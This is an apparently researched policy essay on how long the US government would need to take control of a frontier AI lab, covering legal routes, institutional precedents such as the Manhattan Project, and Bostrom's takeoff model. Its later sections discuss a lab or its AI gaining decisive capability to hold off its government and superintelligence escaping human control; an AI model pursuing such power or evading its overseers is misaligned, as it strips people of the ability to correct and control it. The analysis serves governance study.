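President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, on 27 March 2020, two weeks after he declared a national emergency over Covid.

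Fear sped up both the PATRIOT Act and the CARES Act, but they also had advantages that a takeover law would lack. The Justice Department had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years, which gave the drafters a starting point. They also won over doubters by making several powers expire after four years. The CARES Act mostly paid people and companies, using existing tax offices, banks and state unemployment offices. Few organised interests had a reason to fight it.

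The 2008 financial crisis led to one fast law and one slow one, which shows how much a law's content affects the time it takes to pass. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and within eighteen days Congress had authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion to support the financial system. But Congress didn't give regulators a permanent power to take over and wind down a large failing financial company until the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure. To grant that power, Congress had to settle who could seize a company, on what grounds, and who would bear the losses. A law for taking over AI labs would raise the same questions.

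Legislators had argued for years before the 2008 crisis about a new regulator for the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 30 July 2008 Congress gave such a regulator stronger powers over the two firms, and 38 days later the regulator put both under government control. Much of its staff came from an agency that already supervised the firms, and the firms' directors consented to the takeover. Nobody in government is publicly known to have drafted a statute for taking over a frontier lab, and no agency has supervised a lab the way that agency supervised the mortgage firms.

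Measures attached to the annual defence bill fall between the emergency laws and the slow ones in how long they take to pass. Congress has enacted a defence bill for 65 consecutive years, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), so legislators use it to pass other measures. Senator Rounds's proposal for an AGI steering committee became law this way in five months, and the chip subsidy programme in under seven. But neither measure forced a company to give anything up, and the chip programme received no money for another 19 months. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill in July 2026, but by late October the vote needed to begin debate had failed in the Senate.

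### The bills that mention nationalization

The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill mentions "potential nationalization" and would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers that refused to take part, or to hand over code, training data or model weights on request, would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

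The programme would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that might escape human control. AGI as most labs describe it would nearly meet this definition, so the clause could apply quite early.

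But the clause would produce only proposals. The department would have 90 days after enactment to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, the plan would be due on 27 January 2028, after the short-timeline date for AGI. Congress would still have to pass another law for any takeover recommended in the plan. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, in a copy from June 2026, listed no action after that, and none is publicly known since.

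Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is much broader than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill but gives the government no more power to take over a lab. She previewed it in December 2025 without legislative text and released nearly 300 pages in March 2026. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the draft would direct the Energy Department to study the nationalization of AI labs. The department would run a programme with the same name and 90-day deadline as the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and could make the same demands for code and weights. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) notes that Blackburn's draft includes proposals from colleagues in both parties, so she probably copied this part from their bill. The draft's reference to nationalization is therefore weak evidence that she or the administration had begun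 to plan for it.

The foundation also argues that the programme would get no new money and that storing model weights at the Energy Department would attract foreign spies. The department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. A takeover meant to stop China from stealing AGI could fail if officials copied the weights to an agency with that record.

Blackburn had not introduced the draft as a bill by September 2026, when *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) still called it a "discussion draft". It is not publicly known to have been introduced since. So in early December, neither text was close to becoming law.

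### What the Defense Production Act could compel

A president who cannot wait for Congress would probably look first to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act's reach depends on exactly what the government demands.

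The government has its strongest case under the Defense Production Act when it asks for priority. It can require a company to fill a defence order before all others, so the Pentagon could be served first if it ordered a model that Anthropic already sells. Agencies use this power routinely. The act also lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden used that power in 2023 to require safety-test results.

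A demand for the same model without the company's limits on its use is harder to judge. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government would argue that it wants an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of its service and that it does not sell Claude without them to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favours the government, although presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

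The legal case for an order to retrain the model would be weaker still. The act's regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could answer that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous text, and a company might also argue that its training choices are protected speech.

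A state takeover would go well beyond these demands. To have the final say over a lab's best systems, officials would need the power to choose its training runs, replace its managers and stop it from using a model internally. They can't do any of this under the priority power. The act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

Officials might get further by targeting the lab's suppliers. The allocation power covers facilities, so a president could try to direct data-centre capacity away from a lab that refused to cooperate. This could delay *A* or *D* while he sought command of the lab, which the order itself would not give him. jhallard estimates that moving existing capacity to another lab could take only weeks, if that lab could use it. No court has ruled on such an order.

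The act also needs regular renewal. Congress extended it for five years in 2014 and six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, but has since relied on shorter extensions. One of these ran out in September 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of that autumn's stopgap spending law contained another extension. Several other programmes' extensions in the draft ran to 11 December, so the act's probably does too. Trump was still using the act in October to expand petroleum production, and Congress will probably renew it. But a lapse would remove the most obvious shortcut at a time when officials might need it.

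### Emergency economic powers and the steel seizure case

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block or regulate transactions that involve foreign interests. A president could use the Act to freeze a foreign investor's stake in a lab or to forbid deals with Chinese companies. It gives no general power to take over an American company, and it allows the confiscation of foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States.

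Export controls, which rest on a different law, have already worked quickly. Anthropic said that it halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of such controls, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. The government kept finished products off the market for nearly three weeks without a new law.

On 8 April 1952, with a steel strike hours away and the Korean War still going on, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. A trial judge ruled against the government on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June. Six of the nine justices held that Truman had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the mills. In an influential concurrence,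 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he defies its will. Congress had considered and rejected a general seizure power for labour disputes in 1947.

A president who seized a lab today would face the same objection. He could point to one surviving statute, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets him take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for military goods. But the section refers to plants, mines and "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and it is unclear whether courts would apply it to a lab and its models. Truman's lawyers did not claim to have met its conditions even when he seized the steel mills.

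The steel seizure still lasted 55 days, and a seizure that long could matter more for AI. A court can return a steel mill to its owner with little permanently changed. If officials copied a lab's weights in that time, a court could order them to delete the copies, but it could not undo what they had learned from them or done with them.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property, a ruling that would probably cover model weights and training methods. Owners can normally claim the money afterwards, so the duty to pay need not delay a taking that Congress has authorised. It affects timing mainly because legislators may hesitate to authorise a taking that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If Congress hasn't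 authorised the taking, the owner's better remedy is to ask a judge to stop it.

### From a signed order to working control

An order can take legal effect as soon as an official signs it. But officials control the lab in practice only when they can decide what it trains and who uses the result, and people inside the lab carry out those decisions.

Anthropic's lawsuits show how long the courts can take. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal finding on 3 March, and his department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. On 25 September, 206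 days after Hegseth's finding, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November.

The DC Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on it might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who warned that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. The ruling makes the threat of that label more credible, and a credible threat can work without a court case. Rozenshtein makes the same point about the Defense Production Act. In this dispute, however, Anthropic kept its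 limits, and the government won only the right to stop using Claude. Even that involved a six-month timetable for removing software from the Pentagon's own systems.

In a government takeover of a lab, the early court rulings matter more than the final one. Because refusing an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, the lab would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. The takeover might stop in its first week if the judge granted the request, but otherwise it could proceed for months while the case continued. A shock that frightened Congress would probably also make judges more cautious about blocking the president.

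Employees could delay the government even after it had won in court, because an order to a company doesn't stop its researchers from resigning. jhallard, who worked at a frontier lab, imagines the Pentagon forcing Anthropic to deliver a version of Claude without its refusals. In this scenario, staff stop working late and document everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month. The slowdown spreads to the company's other research, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

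The scenario is invented, and its argument depends on a few researchers having knowledge that nobody has written down. That is plausible for a lab in 2026. Once AI does most of the research, the government should lose less when researchers leave, provided officials can get into the systems and the AI follows their instructions. They would then need passwords, encryption keys and people who understand the lab's computing clusters. With only a copy of the weights, they could run the current model but not train the next one.

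### The legal part of the response time

The table gives the time from a decision to use each route until the order or law takes effect. For emergency laws, the time runs from the shock or the declaration of an emergency. The first two routes lead only to soft control.

| Route | Time until it takes effect | What the government gets | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls or exclusion from contracts | Days | Limits on who uses a finished model | No say over training |
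| Defense Production Act order | Days | Priority access to existing models, perhaps on the government's terms | A judge could suspend broader demands within days |
| Seizure by presidential order | One day | Formal command of the lab | Probably unlawful; the Supreme Court ended Truman's after 55 days |
| Emergency law | Two to seven weeks | A takeover, if Congress writes one | Needs a severe shock and a text that is nearly ready |
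| Annual defence bill | Five to seven months | New powers, possibly without money | Needs agreement in both houses and the president's signature |
| Ordinary law | Two to three and a half years | New powers and money | May never pass |

The legal part of *L* therefore ranges from two weeks to about three and a half years for a takeover that courts would probably uphold against an unwilling lab. The lower end is optimistic, because the laws that passed within three weeks mostly authorised spending. With a severe shock and a draft ready, one to three months is more realistic, since the PATRIOT Act took 45 days and a judge might suspend the first orders. Without a draft, even a severe shock might not produce a law that quickly. After Lehman's failure, Congress took 22 months to agree on how the government could take over a giant financial firm.

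## How long new national security institutions take to set up

Even with a lawful order to take over a lab, the government would need an organisation to carry it out. No federal agency has run a frontier lab, so the government would have to create a new agency, enlarge an existing body or pay companies to do the work. It has done all three in past emergencies, and the time each took is a rough guide to the institutional part of *L*.

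### Eight American precedents

The first table gives four dates for each of eight bodies: the event that exposed a need, the law or order that met it, the day the body began work, and its first full operation. For Cyber Command, the last date is when the Pentagon formally declared it fully operational. For the other seven, it is the date of an early result or an organisational milestone, and choosing a different one could move the date by years.

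| Body | Triggering event | Decision | Opening | First full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Einstein's warning reaches Roosevelt, 11 October 1939 | Senior officials approve a full effort, 16 December 1941 | Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, 13 August 1942 | First atomic test, 16 July 1945 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Law, 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947 | First weapons tests under the commission, April 1948 |
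| NASA | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Law, 29 July 1958 | 1 October 1958 | Army's main rocket team joins, 1 July 1960 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Law, 25 November 2002 | Most of its agencies join, 1 March 2003 | Later than August 2007, judging by federal audits |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Law, 17 December 2004 | 22 April 2005 | Order strengthens its hand over other agencies, 30 July 2008 |
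| Cyber Command | Malware found on classified military networks, October 2008 | Defense secretary's order, 23 June 2009 | 21 May 2010 | 31 October 2010 |
| Space Force | China destroys a satellite in a test, 11 January 2007 | Law, 20 December 2019 | Same day | Last of its three original field commands opens, 23 August 2021 |
| Operation Warp Speed | US declares a Covid health emergency, 31 January 2020 | Announcement, 15 May 2020 | Same day | First vaccine authorised, 11 December 2020 |

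The second table gives the intervals in months, mostly rounded to whole months.

| Body | Event to decision | Decision to opening | Event to opening | Decision to full operation | Event to full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 26 | 8 | 34 | 43 | 69 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 12 | 5 | 17 | 20 | 32 |
| NASA | 10 | 2 | 12 | 23 | 33 |
| Homeland Security | 14 | 3 | 18 | More than 56 | More than 71 |
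| Director of National Intelligence | 39 | 4 | 43 | 43 | 83 |
| Cyber Command | 8 | 11 | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Space Force | 155 | 0 | 155 | 20 | 175 |
| Operation Warp Speed | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | 10 |

The median body opened 18 or 19 months after the event that prompted it, but three or four months after the decision to create it. For most of the wait, officials were arguing about whether to create the body and what powers to give it. The median time from decision to full operation was about 21 months.

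Some of the starting dates are debatable. No single shock led to the Space Force, which took 18 months to open if measured from President Trump's public order in June 2018. Congress created the intelligence director's office more than three years after the September 2001 attacks, but five months after the commission on the attacks recommended it in July 2004.

### Opening and full operation at Homeland Security

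The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk activities in January 2003, before most of the agencies had joined. It warned that large organisations can need five to seven years for such a change. In August 2007 it found that the department had generally achieved 78 of 171 performance expectations and generally failed to achieve 83. It could not assess the other ten. The department did not get a clean audit opinion on all its financial statements until December 2013, almost eleven years after it opened.

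The agencies carried on with their old work throughout. Border officers inspected passports on 1 March 2003 much as they had the day before. Setting up joint management of the agencies, with common systems for hiring, buying and accounting, took years. A lab under new government command could likewise keep training models from the first day, long before the officials in charge could judge or redirect the work.

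A new institution can be formally declared operational years before it is fully built. Cyber Command was declared "fully operational" in October 2010, but the 133 teams that the Pentagon later planned for it reached full capability only in May 2018.

### The Manhattan Project, from letter to test

In August 1939, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany was probably pursuing the research. Roosevelt was preoccupied with the war in Europe, and more than two months passed before he saw Alexander Sachs, the economist who brought him the letter. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, recounts that the president worried about money at their first meeting but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. His Advisory Committee on Uranium met nine days later.

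The committee then moved slowly. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the army and navy each had one officer on it. On 1 November 1939 the members recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments. The first money, the $6,000 for Fermi's group, came in February 1940, split equally between the army and navy. After a second meeting in April, the members were willing to continue only on a small scale, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Most of the research in 1939 and 1940 took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

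In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush needed less than ten minutes to get Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the uranium committee. Physicists could now get money without relying on the army and navy. But the new committee had authority only to do research, not to develop and buy weapons, so in June 1941 Roosevelt created an Office of Scientific Research and Development, directed by Bush, who reported to the president.

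Bush was still unsure that uranium would help win a war. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and his colleagues feared that it would yield power but no weapon. Their doubt was reasonable, since Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. The National Academy of Sciences did not predict early military use in either of its reviews, in May and July 1941, and in the first it expected a bomb no earlier than 1945.

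Bush changed his mind because of a draft report he received in July 1941 from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

In *The Project*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that the American committee then ignored the report for months. He is right about the committee. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited from Britain in late August, he found that Briggs had locked the British papers in a safe without showing them to the other members. But the draft of the British report dates from July, and in Gosling's account Bush and James Conant, Harvard's president and Bush's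 deputy in this work, responded immediately by strengthening the uranium committee and ordering another scientific review. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, about twelve weeks after the draft arrived.

Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to move as fast as possible but not to start production without further permission. A new review, finished on 6 November 1941, confirmed that a bomb was feasible and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. In December Bush took direct charge of the programme. A high-level meeting approved his arrangements on 16 December, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt's reply to the November findings, a handwritten "OK", is dated 19 January 1942. By then Bush had appointed his programme chiefs and started engineering studies.

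After that, the programme was limited more by time than by money. In March 1942 Roosevelt answered a progress report in two days and stressed speed. The army agreed in June to take over the large-scale work, set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August and was responsible for the whole programme by December. The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, about five months after the army chose the site. The first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944, about 20 months after that site was chosen. The test followed in July 1945.

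The project took 26 months to get from Roosevelt's first briefing to the December decision, and another 43 months to reach the test. Szilard blamed officials for at least a year of the early delay. Some of the early delay was unavoidable, because physicists identified plutonium only in February 1941 and still had to show that it would fission. Officials considering AGI could also lose time to neglect and honest doubt.

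The 43 months are a poor guide to how long a government takeover of AI development would take, because the army had to create an industry, whereas the AI industry already exists. The eight months from the decision to the creation of an army organisation are more relevant, but they were months of total war, and the president no longer needed persuading.

### What sets the pace

A president can create a body by order within weeks if it only rearranges what he already commands. George W. Bush set up a White House Office of Homeland Security 27 days after the September 2001 attacks. But its director, Tom Ridge, had no control over the agencies' budgets, and Congress had to pass a law to put them under one department. Cyber Command needed no law because its forces already belonged to the Pentagon. A private lab does not belong to the executive branch, so the government would need one of the legal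 routes discussed above to gain authority over it. Even the internal design of a state project might need legislation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with power, granted by Congress, to approve or block the training of new models.

New institutions also open faster when they inherit people and buildings. The Atomic Energy Commission took over nearly 4,000 government workers and about 38,000 contractor employees from the army. NASA started with the roughly 8,000 staff and the laboratories of an older aeronautics agency. Recent AI offices have used the same method. The Pentagon formed its chief AI office from several existing units in late 2021, and it was fully operational in 2022, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. But from early 2025, many of its senior leaders and technical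 staff left. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that one head then moved to a missile defence programme and his successor took over in January 2026.

No government organisation exists for training frontier models. The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and cleared scientists, and the National Security Agency knows how to protect secrets, but neither trains models like those of the leading AI labs. If the government took over a private lab, it would inherit the lab's existing organisation. The new institution could therefore open quickly, but officials would depend on the people they had just taken charge of.

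Governments can hire large numbers of people quickly when the job is simple. After Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, the agency hired more than 40,000 airport screeners within a year. By mid-2003 it had dismissed over a thousand of them after background checks. An AGI project would need far fewer people, but many of them would need top-secret clearances. In 2024 the fastest 90% of these clearances took about eight months on average. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and Harris and Harris say a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals.

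The government could waive its rules, as it did for the bomb. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, in deference to the army and navy, excluded foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee, which shut out several of the physicists who had started the work. A year later he made Fermi, an Italian, head of theoretical studies. Waivers would save months but make spying easier, and fear of spying is one of the main reasons for a government takeover.

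New procedures can start working quickly inside an existing agency. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A channel for warnings from labs could probably start just as fast if the National Security Agency or a similar body ran it.

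Secure sites are the slowest part. Moving a few hundred researchers to a guarded campus might take months, as it did at Los Alamos, but data centres are harder. Harris and Harris found that essential infrastructure has lead times of years, that replacing Chinese-made components would also take years, and that security measures which still need technical research would take months to years. They argue that a project cannot simply add security to facilities built without it. Officials could take command of a lab before securing it, but China might still be able to copy its work.

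### Operation Warp Speed and contracts with firms

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines, avoided most of these delays. The health and defence departments ran it together. They signed contracts with six vaccine developers and paid for factories to make doses before the trials had finished. They also used the Defense Production Act to move vaccine makers to the front of suppliers' queues. The companies kept their scientists, laboratories and ownership of their products. The first vaccine was ready for use seven months after the government announced the programme.

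The US government had much of what it needed before it announced Operation Warp Speed. An office in the health department already had experience of paying companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and Congress had approved emergency money in March 2020. Some of the speed also came from work outside the programme. Moderna's vaccine went into its first volunteer on 16 March, two months before the announcement. Pfizer took no federal money for development, only a $1.95 billion advance order for 100 million doses.

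Progress was slower where the government had to deliver a service through states and hospitals. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but the official count at the time was about 2.8 million.

Aschenbrenner expects the labs to work with the government through contracts or a joint venture, broadly as vaccine makers did under Operation Warp Speed. This could start within months if the labs agreed. But the vaccine makers had strong reasons to accept because the government took over much of their financial risk and guaranteed them a buyer, whereas the leading AI labs already have investors and customers. Officials also wanted a finished vaccine, which an independent regulator could test, and did not need to decide how the companies ran their research. A lab working on the same terms would sell its systems to the government but keep the final say over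 the next one, an arrangement that amounts to soft control.

A contract can give the government control of a project that a private company runs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government owned the plant and the plutonium. A lab could operate a state AGI project in the same way, using its own staff and equipment but following the government's instructions. However, DuPont accepted those terms in wartime, for a business it did not want to stay in, whereas a lab would be giving up its most valuable asset. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is contested whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a lab into such a contract.

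Warp Speed is therefore a good model for work that labs would be glad for the government to pay for, such as guarding data centres, hardening networks and building secure computing sites. It offers little guidance on taking command of an unwilling lab.

### The bodies that governments have built for AI

Britain moved first, announcing a £100 million taskforce on the models behind ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. He later wrote that he had found only one full-time researcher on frontier AI in the department. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. By May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published its first test results, on five leading models.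 The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The US institute started later and with less money. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It got a director in February 2024, and the following month Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. In August it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2024, more than a year after the announcement, it published its first pre-release test of a model, done jointly with the British. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which puts more emphasis on standards and competitiveness.

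Both governments set up their institutes without a new law, and both institutes became useful within about 13 months of the first announcement. They managed this by taking on the limited job of testing models that companies choose to share. They have no power to stop a training run or replace a manager. Their record is therefore an encouraging sign of how soon a government can understand a model, but much weaker evidence of how soon it could control a lab.

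The Super Intelligence Force started faster than either institute, first meeting eleven days after Trump announced it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement at that meeting. Any enforcement would go through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. The Force is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Representative Trahan objects in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

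The Justice Department also assembled its own task force quickly from existing parts. Its founding memorandum is dated 13 October, and its members come from offices such as the FBI and the National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The new task force absorbs an AI task force that the department had announced in January.

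The closest precedent for the Super Intelligence Force may be Roosevelt's uranium committee. It was also a small presidential body, and it met within days, more than two years before the full effort to build a bomb began. The Force has more senior members, including the vice president and the defence secretary, so it could turn a conclusion into orders faster. But its early meetings are no better evidence that the government will take over AGI development than the committee's first meeting was that the US would build a bomb.

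### Bodies that never opened

All eight American bodies in the tables were created, which makes governments look better at building institutions than they are. A fair sample would include proposals that failed, but these have no opening date and so can't lengthen the average. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage dangerous atomic facilities, and the Soviet Union blocked it. After September 2001, some reformers wanted a separate domestic intelligence service like Britain's MI5, but Congress never created one. Two years after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, no such project was publicly known.

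Several of the bodies that did open had spent years as failed proposals like these. A commission under the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001, and Congress had not created it by September. The House voted for a separate space corps in July 2017, and negotiators dropped the idea that November. A researcher collecting the data a little earlier would have counted both as failures. The intervals therefore apply only once the government has political approval for a new body.

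With that condition, the precedents suggest that an organisation that inherits a working lab takes three to five months to open, and that it takes one and a half to two years before officials can direct it competently. If the lab cooperates and a contract gives the government command, working control might take about six months. These times are added to the legal part of *L*, unless officials start preparing the organisation while Congress is still debating the law. Vannevar Bush similarly began engineering studies before he had Roosevelt's written approval.

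## Whether a lab with decisive capability could still be taken over

A lab has decisive capability only if it could hold off its own government, so officials could take over such a lab only with its consent. People disagree about whether AI could ever enable a company to hold off the US government while its data centres and managers are in the United States. They also disagree about how long after AGI this would take, which is the time between *A* and *D*.

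### Bostrom's account

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for a project to achieve complete world domination. Decisive capability requires less, because a lab can stay independent without dominating anyone if it can make seizing it impossible, or more damaging than any government would accept. A small country with nuclear weapons can similarly deter an invasion by a power it could never conquer.

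Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a *takeoff*, his term for the rise from roughly human intelligence to something far greater. Once respected scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near, he expected intelligence agencies to start monitoring the leading projects, and any that made enough progress could be "promptly nationalized". Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds this passage politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms aren't already closely tied to the national security state. The Pentagon's use of Claude in classified systems later showed that Carrigan was right about the firms. Close ties make it easier for officials to notice a breakthrough, but they also make officials more dependent on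 the company that achieved it.

Bostrom did not estimate how long nationalisation would take. He was also less confident than the quoted passage suggests. He warned that bureaucracies can be rigid, that industry groups might lobby against talk of danger, and that the subject could become associated with charlatans. He therefore could not rule out that intelligence agencies would miss an intelligence explosion completely, or that political leaders would ignore them if they saw it.

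One of his reasons for doubt has weakened since 2014, when he thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that frontier training now needs many thousands of advanced chips, so other states can probably detect and sabotage a large AI project. It adds that this could change. Until it does, a lab's own government can also find the chips and switch them off.

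### AGI, a lead over rivals, and indispensability

A lab can have AGI without having decisive capability. The economics blog Noahpinion says that AGI is "certainly here", but notes that the world has changed little apart from a boom in data centres. Several companies already have AGI by that broad definition, and none of them could resist federal marshals enforcing a court order.

*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes a more general objection to Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A prisoner much cleverer than his guards, for example, usually stays in prison. The objection is strong where power depends on other people's consent or on equipment that takes years to build, but weaker for hacking, where skill turns into power almost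 directly.

A lab can lead its rivals without having decisive capability. Barnett and Scher list keeping a lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties for a US government AI project. Bostrom looked at six technology races between great powers, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found that the second country followed the first by between one month and five years. Whether a lag of that size matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. In his example, a project that has human-level AI needs nine months before the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival's AI was doing most of the work of improving itself.

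A government's ability to take over the leading lab also depends on how close the second-best lab is. If a rival is a few months behind and progress is steady, officials can confront the leading lab with systems almost as good as its own. A lab has decisive capability only if it is far ahead of everything its government can buy, borrow or commandeer from others.

An indispensable supplier has some leverage over the government, but less than it may seem. During a public quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, Elon Musk said that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Such a company can bargain over terms, but the government's dependence on it also gives officials a reason to take it over.

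### How AI could speed up its own development

Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as a lab can hire researchers and buy computers. Once the system does most of the work, optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance then stays constant, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as *I* rises, growth is faster than exponential.

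A better coding model helps programmers build the next one. Few industries have a loop like this; better steel, as jhallard notes, does not help a mill make still better steel. The loop could strengthen suddenly once AI can replace researchers as well as assist them. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, by Bentham's Bulldog, estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing hundreds of times faster than human cognitive labour, so total research effort could soon far exceed what people alone could supply.

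The supply of chips limits how much this extra labour can speed up progress, because researchers need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of each, a lab with a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips would progress ten times as fast. Ten years of ordinary progress would then take one year. If experiments matter twice as much as labour, speed is proportional to the cube root of labour. The same increase in labour would make progress 4.6 times as fast, and ten years of progress would take 26 months. If labour cannot substitute for experiments beyond a certain point, adding more automated researchers past that point contributes nothing.

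Bostrom thought a lab could quickly rent more computers, and that by the time human-level software existed, there might already be enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies of it. More chips would also help, but new chip factories normally take several years to build. He expected superintelligence to shorten that time greatly, but the lab would need to have it first.

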